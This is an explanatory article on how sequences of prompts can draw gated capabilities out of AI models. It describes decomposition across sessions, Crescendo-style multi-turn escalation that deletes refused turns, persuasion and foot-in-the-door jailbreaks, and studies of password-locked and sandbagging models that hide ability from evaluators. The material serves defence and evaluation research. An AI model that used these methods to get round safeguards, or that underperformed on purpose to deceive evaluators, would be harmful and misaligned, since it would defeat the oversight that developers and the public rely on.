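# Capability-elicitation attacks on AI models: how sequences of prompts unlock gated capabilities

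## What is a capability-elicitation attack, and how does it differ from a single harmful request?

A capability-elicitation attack is a series of requests meant to make an AI model use an ability that its developer withholds from some or all users. Such an ability is a *gated capability*, and any mechanism that withholds it is a *gate*. Examples of gated capabilities include expert help with breaking into computer networks and advanced advice on dangerous biology. The model usually refuses when someone asks for such help outright. An attacker can therefore spread the request over one long conversation or many short ones, so that each message contains little that would trigger the gate.

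A language model produces text one small piece at a time, each time predicting what should come next from the text before it. That text has to fit into the model's *context window*, which typically holds the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. A *session* is one conversation. When a user opens a new one the context window starts afresh, and the model sees nothing of what passed in the last. (Some services add a memory feature that carries notes across, which blurs the line.)

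Developers restrict a model's capabilities with several kinds of gate. In *refusal training*, they train the model further on examples until it declines harmful requests by itself. They may also add a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that makes a model do what its gates should prevent. The term overlaps with "capability-elicitation attack", but a jailbreak can be a single message. A series of requests may include a jailbreak, but it can also succeed without one if the gates rightly allow every answer the attacker collects.

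### What a model can do and what it is willing to do

A refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of the direct requests. Under a jailbreak, which made the model more willing to help without adding to its abilities, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%.

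*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" rules out prompts that supply the ability themselves. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating single French words into English could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary. This definition makes it difficult to show that a model does *not* possess a capability, since a prompt that brings it out may exist but be hard to find.

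A gated capability is one that a model has but that its gates keep it from showing to certain users. Calling the model "unwilling" to show it is imprecise, because some gates sit outside the model. A model may produce an answer that a classifier then blocks, and for the user the result is the same as if the model had refused.

Attackers want a model that is both willing and capable, which is why they target gated models even though others are free to download. Slides for *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) compare the attacker's options by willingness and capability. Open-source models have high willingness but weak capability, while the leading developers' safeguarded models have strong capability but require a jailbreak.

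### A quiz bot with a secret

Suppose a language model runs a quiz. Its instructions contain a list of 1,024 words, which the player also has, and mark one as the answer. The model may answer yes-or-no questions about the answer but must not reveal it. If the player asks "Which word is it?", the model refuses. The player then asks whether the word is in the first half of the list in alphabetical order. Either reply leaves 512 candidates. Each further question halves the list again, so after ten questions only one word is left. The player now knows the answer, even though the model never stated it and gave only the kind of replies it was allowed to give.

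The bot has kept its rule to the letter, so whether its gate has failed depends on how one defines success for the attacker. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, separate two kinds. A "security adversary" tries to force a specific forbidden output, and either gets it or does not. An "inferential adversary" tries to learn something forbidden from outputs that may all be acceptable, and so can succeed by degrees. They measure the inferential kind by how far the attacker's belief in the correct answer has moved:

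leakage = p(after) × log [ p(after) / p(before) ]

Here p(before) and p(after) are the probabilities the attacker assigns to the right answer before and after questioning the model. The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, although only the second leaves the attacker with an answer worth acting on. Multiplying by p(after) gives the second rise more weight.

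In the quiz bot example, the player starts with a probability of 1/1,024, and each reply doubles it. By this measure, using base-two logarithms, the leakage is 5/32 (about 0.16) after five replies, 4.5 after nine, and 10 after ten. The tenth reply therefore adds more than half of the total, although the tenth question looks just like the first. Someone checking the questions one at a time would have no reason to stop at the tenth.

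*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) takes the same reasoning to its limit. If a filter on a model's outputs lets through as few as two different replies, those replies can stand for zero and one, and a user could in principle recover any forbidden text one binary digit at a time. This is a theoretical worst case, which assumes that the model makes no mistakes in the encoding and that nothing blocks the instructions for it. The paper also acknowledges a practical limit on the wider family of attacks: the user has to know how the pieces fit together. The quiz player knows this because the list is public and halving it takes no skill, but someone seeking a gated capability may not.

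Some real systems resemble the quiz bot. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model they call Taboo to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever saying it. They note as a limitation that people can sometimes guess the word from the hints. Gandalf, a public web game described in *Gandalf the Red* (2025), gives a bot a password and challenges players to extract it. Since the game opened in May 2023, more than a million players have sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses. Players move to the next level by entering the password, no matter how the bot gave it away.

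### One request, one conversation, many sessions

The simplest case is a single harmful request, such as "Which word is it?" The message states what the user wants, and a reply that complied would contain the forbidden word, so a filter needs nothing beyond that exchange. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, call a safeguard "stateless" if it decides from the current request alone, and point out that such a safeguard is in principle sufficient for direct requests. A disguised request may still get through, but only because the filter fails to recognize evidence that is present in the message.

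In a *multi-turn attack*, the request unfolds over several messages in one conversation. The player might coax the bot, message by message, until it reveals the word. The last reply is then forbidden in itself, and a filter that reads only that reply could catch it. Or the player might ask the ten halving questions in a row. No reply is forbidden in that case, but the transcript shows the list shrinking towards one word. The model and a filter that reads the whole conversation have access to that transcript, while a stateless filter would miss the pattern.

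The player can also open a new session for every question, so that the bot sees only "Does the word come before *maple*?" in one session and a similar question about another word in the next. The player records the answers on paper. The secret word has to stay the same from session to session, as the contents of a model's training do. This method is the purest form of a *decomposition attack*, which splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts and combines the answers outside the model. The parts need not resemble one another as the quiz questions do. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the harmless example of someone with a robotics project who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions have little in common on the surface, and only that person knows they belong to one project.

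Isak and Dressman (2026) note in *Magnet* that an attacker retains information from one conversation to the next, while the model does not. When they sent the same parts of a task in one message, across one conversation and in separate sessions, the average attack success rates were 18.7%, 26% and 37.4%, respectively.

| | One harmful request | Several messages, one conversation | Separate sessions |
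|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz bot | "Which word is it?" | Coaxing, or ten halving questions in a row | One halving question in each of ten sessions |
| Where the harm is visible | In the request, and in any reply that complies | In the final reply, or in the transcript as a whole | Only in the combined answers, outside the model |
| Who holds the intent | The attacker, who states or disguises it in the message | The attacker, though the transcript may betray it | The attacker alone; no session need contain it |
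| What a filter sees | All of it | All of it, if the filter reads the whole conversation | One ordinary question at a time |

Sun and colleagues set three conditions so that not every clever prompt counts as decomposition. The service must refuse the task when asked directly. The attacker's own model must be unable to complete the task without the service. And the task must split into two or more requests that a stateless filter should allow, none of them enough alone. The quiz bot meets these conditions because it refuses the direct question, an unaided guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and a filter should allow each halving question. The conditions exclude cases where one of the parts is itself a forbidden request, since better filtering of single messages would stop those.

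An attack split across separate sessions differs in kind from a single harmful request because its individual requests need not look suspicious. Suppose players question a bot about a secret word, and each answer halves the number of possible words. Ten players who ask one question each learn very little, but one player who asks all ten under different names learns the word. The bot's records could be identical in both cases, and Sun and colleagues show that the same is true of services in general. The harm depends on who combines the answers, which the service cannot see.

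For the same reason, it is not obvious what a defender should look for. Isak and Dressman would check whether a user has accumulated the components of something harmful, whatever reasons the user gave. They object to the more obvious test, intent, because it is a property of the prompt, and a user can reword a prompt. In the quiz, their approach means counting how many candidate words each player has left, however innocent the questions sound. This count is harder to evade by rewording, but it works only if the service knows which questions came from the same player.

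### "Elicitation" as evaluators use the word

Among people who test AI models, "elicitation" is a legitimate practice that means drawing out the most a model can do, so that nobody underestimates it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: better prompts, tools such as a command line or internet access, picking the best of several answers, and having the model revise its work or several copies criticise one another. AISI cites research that equates the gains with a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power spent on training. It also uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing budget.

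Kaunismaa and colleagues use "elicitation attack" more narrowly, to mean collecting harmless answers from a safeguarded model and training an open-source model on them, which brings out harmful abilities in the open-source model. This is one way to exploit a series of permitted answers, but a capability-elicitation attack in the wider sense need not involve any training.

An evaluator who has tried every technique and found nothing cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the techniques were too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues dealt with this by building models whose hidden ability they knew in advance. They trained a capable model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The resulting *password-locked model* performs well only when given the password. The researchers then tried to recover the ability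 without using the password, and could measure how much of it each method brought back.

*Fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little further, was very effective. On tasks that call for long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often unlocked others as well, even when these had different passwords. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, in which the model produces its own attempts and training rewards the correct ones. The results were less consistent. This method worked where the locked model was already sometimes right, but did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that was so rarely right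 that there was little to reward.

These experiments used fine-tuning both to lock and to unlock the models, so the lock may have been shallow. The researchers checked this on a small artificial task by training models from scratch in the locked state. These models could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as much data. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study, made the test harder in another way by adding models whose abilities were hidden by "circuit-breaking", a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of selected content. It reports that prompting could still recover the ability on multiple-choice questions from both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken ones.

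A blind contest later that year showed how much an evaluation depends on what the evaluator is allowed to do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, some of which hid their ability in tests, and another team tried to identify them. Using prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly. When allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. The score was still poor because training sometimes improved the honest models too. Training was more useful for recovering hidden ability. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task worked on every model that was hiding ability, while training on demonstrations of other tasks did not. Taylor, Black and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that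 conceals its ability for its own reasons.

Researchers still use password-locked models as test beds. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) recovered suppressed performance by switching off selected components inside a model. They distinguish this strategic underperformance, or *sandbagging*, from refusal on safety grounds. A sandbagging model presents a bad answer as its best, while the quiz bot says openly that it will not tell, so the player knows it is withholding something.

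An evaluator's methods also require access that most attackers lack. The attacker whom Isak and Dressman describe can send any prompts and tool requests and see the responses, in as many sessions as they like, but cannot change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or inspect its safeguards. This attacker cannot fine-tune the model on a demonstration of the forbidden task, and anyone who had a correct demonstration would already have part of what they wanted. Training easily unlocks a password-locked model, but we can infer little from that about how well a gate on a hosted model withstands prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues call their models a poor fit for testing jailbreaks because they made no special effort to harden them against any. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model as an evaluator would.

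## Which capabilities do developers gate, and how?

Developers of the strongest hosted models withhold help with cyberattacks and with advanced biology and chemistry, and they try to stop competitors from copying a model by collecting its answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a detailed account of its gates. They are easy to study because the company offers one underlying model under two names. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has strong gates, to everyone. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those gates lifted, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. The current versions, presented in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), keep the same division.

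### What lies behind the gates

In cybersecurity, Anthropic withholds practical skills from general users as well as knowledge about hacking. Mythos-class models can find flaws in software, write *exploits* (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and carry out the other steps of an intrusion, from scouting a network to moving through it. Anthropic restricts these skills because they make attacks cheaper and easier, and because people who could profit from attacks have good reason to seek such skills out.

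The AI Security Institute (AISI) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models compromised the network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a vulnerability. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 in computing costs. Because the safeguards were disabled, the test measured the model's ability and not the strength of OpenAI's gates. The network also had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a member of the public should not expect the same result against a real company.

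Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump on other tests. On hard challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty class.

Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of biology and chemistry questions related to biological weapons, but with Fable 5 it extended the gate to most questions in both fields. Its reasons were that well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and that models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help doctors treat patients or help someone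 design a dangerous virus.

Evidence on the newest version, Mythos 5.2, is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an exercise from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Of 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 estimated that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not crossed the company's next threshold for biological risk.

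In *distillation*, a developer copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. No single output has to be dangerous, because the ability transfers through thousands of them together. Anthropic worries that a copy could have near-frontier abilities without any of the original's gates. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes distillation on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts. The elicitation attack that Kaunismaa and colleagues studied is also a form of distillation. Anthropic's programmes for vetted users cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, but not distillation.

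A narrower gate covers parts of AI development. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Fable also switches to another model for some requests about building frontier language models, such as work on large-scale training infrastructure or AI chip design.

Anthropic draws many of these lines by *uplift*, meaning what an attacker can do with the gated model that they couldn't do with other available tools. For example, Anthropic aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models would miss. If those models could also find a flaw, the company saw more benefit in letting Fable find and fix it. The boundary therefore depends on competitors' products, so a skill that gives an attacker a lot of uplift one month may give very little a few months later, even though the model has not changed.

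### How each gate works

Refusal training acts inside the model, so it needs no second system and can take the whole conversation into account. But attackers can manipulate that same model directly, as the jailbreak of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats refusal training as one of several layers and acknowledges that none is perfect alone.

Classifiers are separate from the main model. Anthropic runs them on every request to Fable, and they can stop an answer partway through. They check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved notes, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block. Anthropic trains its biology classifier from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, about what content to allow or block. The company can rewrite those rules and retrain the classifier without changing the main model. After Amazon researchers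 found a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber gates in June 2026, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks.

With *fallback*, a less capable model answers the blocked request. Fable's blocked cyber requests currently go to Claude Opus 4.8, and those about biology, chemistry and AI development go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch and stay with the weaker model until the user changes back. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, which would be valuable for distillation, get no fallback.

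Fallback withholds only the difference in capability between two models. According to Anthropic's system card for the first version, Fable 5 performs roughly as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not trigger, and as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. How much fallback withholds therefore depends on the weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scores 85.1% on a protein-design test and that the newer Opus 5.5 scores 82.6% with its safeguards off. Fallback to an ungated Opus 5.5 would withhold very little protein-design skill.

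The weaker fallback model also needs its own gates. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. This is partly good news for Anthropic, since those attackers got only the weaker model's help, but the weaker model should have refused to give it.

Under restricted access, a developer vets users before they can send any requests. Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. The June release was less restrictive, giving the public the same underlying model as the vetted group but without access to certain subjects.

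All these gates leave the ability inside the model. A developer can instead try to remove it, by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or by training the finished model further until it loses the knowledge. Removal is most useful for models that anyone can download, because users can run them without the developer's classifiers. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises an October 2026 study of data filtering in downloadable protein models. The filtering was effective and selective, but might not survive fine-tuning. Further training has a similar weakness, since fine-tuning could undo the circuit-breaking in *The Elicitation Game*. Removal also takes the ability away from everyone, including vetted scientists, so a developer could not use it to make Fable and Mythos from one model.

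### Four categories and a safety margin

Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of use. In the table, *penetration testing* means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does, and a *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Creating malware, sabotaging power or water systems, smuggling out stolen data | Block everything |
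| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other available models miss | Block until better controls can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably an error |

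Anthropic regards every security skill as *dual use* to some degree, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Even the prohibited category includes techniques that defenders use regularly. Anthropic blocks them because they offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, or because the possible harm is so great. The scheme does not cover misconduct such as fraud without malware, cheating in games and automated scraping of websites, which other classifiers may or may not cover.

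A classifier can err by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. Moving its boundary reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Anthropic sets the boundary so that a request passes only if it looks very clearly safe, which means some probably harmless requests are blocked too. Anthropic calls this range of blocked requests the *safety margin*, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

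Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 requests about security are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly blocking 5% of the rest. It then blocks 4,995 harmless requests, about 50 for every harmful one. If the developer widens the classifier's safety margin to catch the last harmful request, and the share of harmless requests it blocks doubles to 10%, it blocks another 4,995 harmless requests to catch that one. This can still be worthwhile if a single missed request might contribute to a catastrophe, which is roughly Anthropic's argument about biology.

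The margin also makes small failures less likely to cause harm. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and when the margin is wide, that behaviour may well be a harmless one the classifier blocked out of caution. Anthropic puts the June bypass in this category.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it warns that people who use Fable for routine cybersecurity tasks should expect high rates of fallback. To discourage coordinated attacks on the gates, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before an answer begins. It does not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity. It says that it chose the charged categories because they had the fewest false alarms, which suggests that false alarms are more common in cybersecurity.

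The gates can also affect work in unrelated fields. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. paddo attributes the gap of 5.1 points to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks with no cyber content. For version 5.2, Anthropic reports scores on a scientific research test of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable, a gap well within the margin of error. Because the two tests cover different tasks, the smaller gap does not establish that the gates have become more precise.

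### The same request from a defender and an attacker

A company's security team might ask a model to check whether a vulnerability in a web server is exploitable, to decide what to repair first. An attacker might ask the same thing to decide where to break in. The two requests can be identical, and so can the correct answers. Anthropic accepts that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one only in who is doing the work and who authorised it. A claim of permission in the prompt doesn't reliably distinguish them, because an attacker can make the same claim.

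Biology has the same difficulty, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples from medicine. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Blocking every request about growing pathogens or isolating toxins would obstruct this kind of research. But if a gate allowed every request with a plausible medical purpose, attackers could make one up, and Anthropic believes that sophisticated attackers already know how to present dangerous work as ordinary research.

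Vulnerability research is one example of how developers decide what to block. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers from learning about a flaw, provided that the finder reports it responsibly. Writing an exploit shifts the balance towards attackers, which is a reason to allow the search for flaws but block the writing of exploits. The company adopted roughly that rule in September 2026. The rule also hinders defenders, because a working exploit is often the most convincing proof that a flaw is serious.

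Security researchers were complaining about blocks before Fable 5 appeared. In a newsletter from late May 2026, AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help analyse malware that targeted Claude Code. The tool refused and pointed to a programme for verified security professionals. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* is a security researcher's account of a similar block, which came with advice to try an older model if it kept happening. The researcher registered with the programme and was approved for dual-use work a few days later.

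Anthropic's later list of benign uses includes taking malware apart to study it, so by that list Fable should have helped AppSec Santa. But Anthropic also lists malware analysis as a use for its lowest tier of verified access. A defender reading both lists could not be sure whether to apply for that access.

The biology gate at launch was broader still. In a test of 120 questions at seconds0.pages.dev, Fable 5 blocked harmless exam questions, including one about which senses detect chemicals. In Claude Code, the block appeared as an error, and no weaker model answered instead. When several AI agents work together, one such error can halt the whole job.

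Anthropic does not dispute that it blocks too much. It says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use the model without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. It also states in its usage policy that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

Anthropic has since narrowed both gates. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Students, clinicians and people with everyday medical questions get most of the benefit. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain gated, and Anthropic still does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

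Anthropic changed its cyber gate with Fable 5.1 in September. According to the system card, the gate still blocks risky dual-use exchanges but now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs still trigger fallback. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session, and elsewhere in the same announcement described this as 60% fewer false positives. The two quantities differ because part of the drop comes from permitting work that the company used to block on purpose. Interventions could therefore fall by 60% even if the classifier were no better at telling defenders from attackers.

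### Vetting the user

If a provider cannot tell from a request whether the user is a defender or an attacker, it can ask for evidence about the user. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities, and is open to individuals and organisations. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is for the few teams that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

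Applicants must provide more evidence for riskier access. An individual shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access has to document its security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and attest that it runs background checks on staff. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access to 25. It forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

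Vetting can delay access and does not rule out misuse. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has lengthened the wait for Red Team Access. Approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. An identity check also cannot establish what a person will do later or who else might get hold of the account. Anthropic therefore requires approved users to secure their accounts and, with some exceptions, to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. An approved security firm needs separate permission to pass the model on to its clients, and so far Anthropic accepts only arrangements in which the clients cannot prompt the model themselves.

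A parallel programme for the life sciences gives vetted researchers access to Mythos with biology safeguards suited to professional work, while the other safeguards stay on. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only certain US organisations could use it, so a biologist elsewhere with a legitimate project would have had to use a weaker model. Anthropic was discussing wider access with the US government at the time.

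OpenAI also gates cyber skills. AISI had to test the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment, where such safeguards can be active. OpenAI also seems to have a separate version for security work, since Anthropic's comparison of cyber scores sets Mythos 5.2 against GPT-6 Cyber rather than the general GPT-6 Astra. Their scores, 76.3% and 61%, come from different sets of tasks and so cannot be used to rank the two models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon appears in the same comparison without a cyber score. Google has joined Amazon, Microsoft and others in helping Anthropic draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

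## Why do models that refuse once give way later in a conversation?

A model that refuses once can give way later because it generates each reply afresh from everything in its context window, and its earlier refusal is only one part of that text. By then the conversation contains new material, and the attacker may have reworded the request, perhaps using clues from the refusal. Chat services also usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next.

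Developers need to know which explanation matters more, because each calls for a different defense. They should train and test their models on long conversations if earlier messages weaken the gate, but count and limit attempts if a long conversation mainly gives attackers more of them. Experiments so far give some support to both explanations, and their relative importance differs from model to model.

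### How earlier messages affect the next answer

The best-known early multi-turn attack is Crescendo, from researchers at Microsoft. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a conversation that opens with a harmless general question and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps. Each message refers back to the model's last answer, so the attacker hardly has to mention the goal. For example, if a quiz bot has a secret word, a player might ask it to chat about trees, then to say more about a few it mentioned, then to pick the one that would suit a quiz. The player never names the secret because the bot supplies all the important words.

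Russinovich and colleagues measured how much each step contributed, using Llama 2 70B, a Meta model whose word probabilities they could inspect. They chose a mild goal, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The three messages asked about the history of swearing, then about one particular word, then for a paragraph using it. The researchers treated a reply that began with "Sure" as compliance and one that began with "I" (as in "I cannot") as refusal.

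With all three messages, the last request had a 99.9% chance of success. Without the opening message, the chance was 17.3%. But when the last message named the swear word instead of calling it "it", the chance fell below 1%, even with the same history. The earlier messages therefore helped only when the last one avoided the word that would have triggered a refusal.

They also fed the model its own previous answer one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance rose as the answer grew, and it still reached 100% after they deleted the most influential sentence, so the effect came from the accumulated text rather than one phrase. The rise faltered where the model's answer included a reminder that the word was controversial. The experiment tested one old model on one mild task and used the first word of the reply as a proxy for the whole, but few experiments isolate the effect of context so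 directly.

Models that refuse once probably give way later partly because a language model continues the text already in the conversation. After several helpful answers on a subject, another helpful answer is a natural continuation. Refusal training may do little to counter this. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that developers often train refusals on short conversations with a single request.

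### Asking in a different way

Rewording a request can change a model's answer even without a long conversation. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, using seven principles from the psychology of persuasion, such as deference to authority and a sense of shared identity. They asked three models for help making six regulated substances, matched each persuasive prompt with a control prompt of similar length and tone, and ran 126,000 conversations. The models gave at least partial help in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of the persuasive ones, and all three were susceptible.

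Some small changes had large effects. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with one request rose from 6% to 66% when the prompt attributed the request to a relative instead of a stranger.

Most of the published examples fit into a single message, so they show the effect of framing but tell us little about how a model gives way over several turns. The exception is commitment, or the foot-in-the-door technique. The user first made an easier, related request, which the model granted, and then made the real one. Compliance rose from 47% to 83%, the largest increase for any principle. Crescendo follows the same pattern over more turns. Meincke and colleagues caution against ranking the principles, however, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each prompt.

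The percentages also do not measure how often these models help with drug synthesis in general, because the team picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Persuasion can make no visible difference when a model always refuses or always complies.

Meincke and colleagues don't know why persuasion works on models. Their best guess is that models learn from human writing in which people defer to experts and keep to their commitments, and that later training rewards polite, cooperative replies. The effect can also reverse. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that "compliance rates plummet" when newer models detect a persuasion tactic. For this reason, the researchers had to make some of their appeals less obvious.

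### What the attacker learns from a refusal

After a refusal, an attacker can find out which wording caused it and try another. Russinovich and colleagues built this into a tool that runs Crescendo automatically, using GPT-4 to write the messages. When the target model refuses, the tool deletes the refused question from the target's conversation but keeps it in a separate record, then tries a different question. It can do this up to ten times. Users of some chat services can do the same by hand by editing and resending a message.

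A model that seems to refuse and then comply may therefore have no record of the refusal, because the conversation it receives includes only the exchanges that went smoothly.

Attacks that respond to the model's answers also seem to work better than attacks that follow a script. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated multi-turn attacks under equal conditions. Two of them, Crescendo and XTeaming, write each message based on the conversation so far, and they ranked in the top two on all four target models. The other three plan their messages in advance. The attacks also differ in other ways, so Zhang and colleagues say only that adaptation may explain the result.

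### How often multi-turn attacks succeed

Much of the concern about multi-turn attacks goes back to a 2024 study by Li and colleagues at Scale AI. They hired experienced *red-teamers*, people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, and asked them to break four defences that had held up well in automated tests. The tasks were 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing models. Up to three red-teamers could try each request, with 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and an AI classifier then checked the successes.

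The human red-teamers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. One of these was Cygnet, a closed model from Gray Swan AI. Its developers had reported that no automated attack succeeded, but the red-teamers got through on 70.4% of the requests. On the other three defences, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

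They also attacked a model that had gone through *unlearning*, further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. On 43 biosecurity questions, the humans' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. So some of the knowledge was still in the model, though it was hard to reach. The red-teamers, who had no technical background in biosecurity, did worse here than against any of the HarmBench defences, even though they had no time limit per question within a total of 240 hours.

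Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated attacks directly. The people had several messages, several attempts and sometimes several colleagues, while every automated attack had to work within a single message. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one message, but nobody asked the red-teamers to try with only one. The study showed that the defences were weaker than they had appeared, but not how much of the difference came from the length of the conversations.

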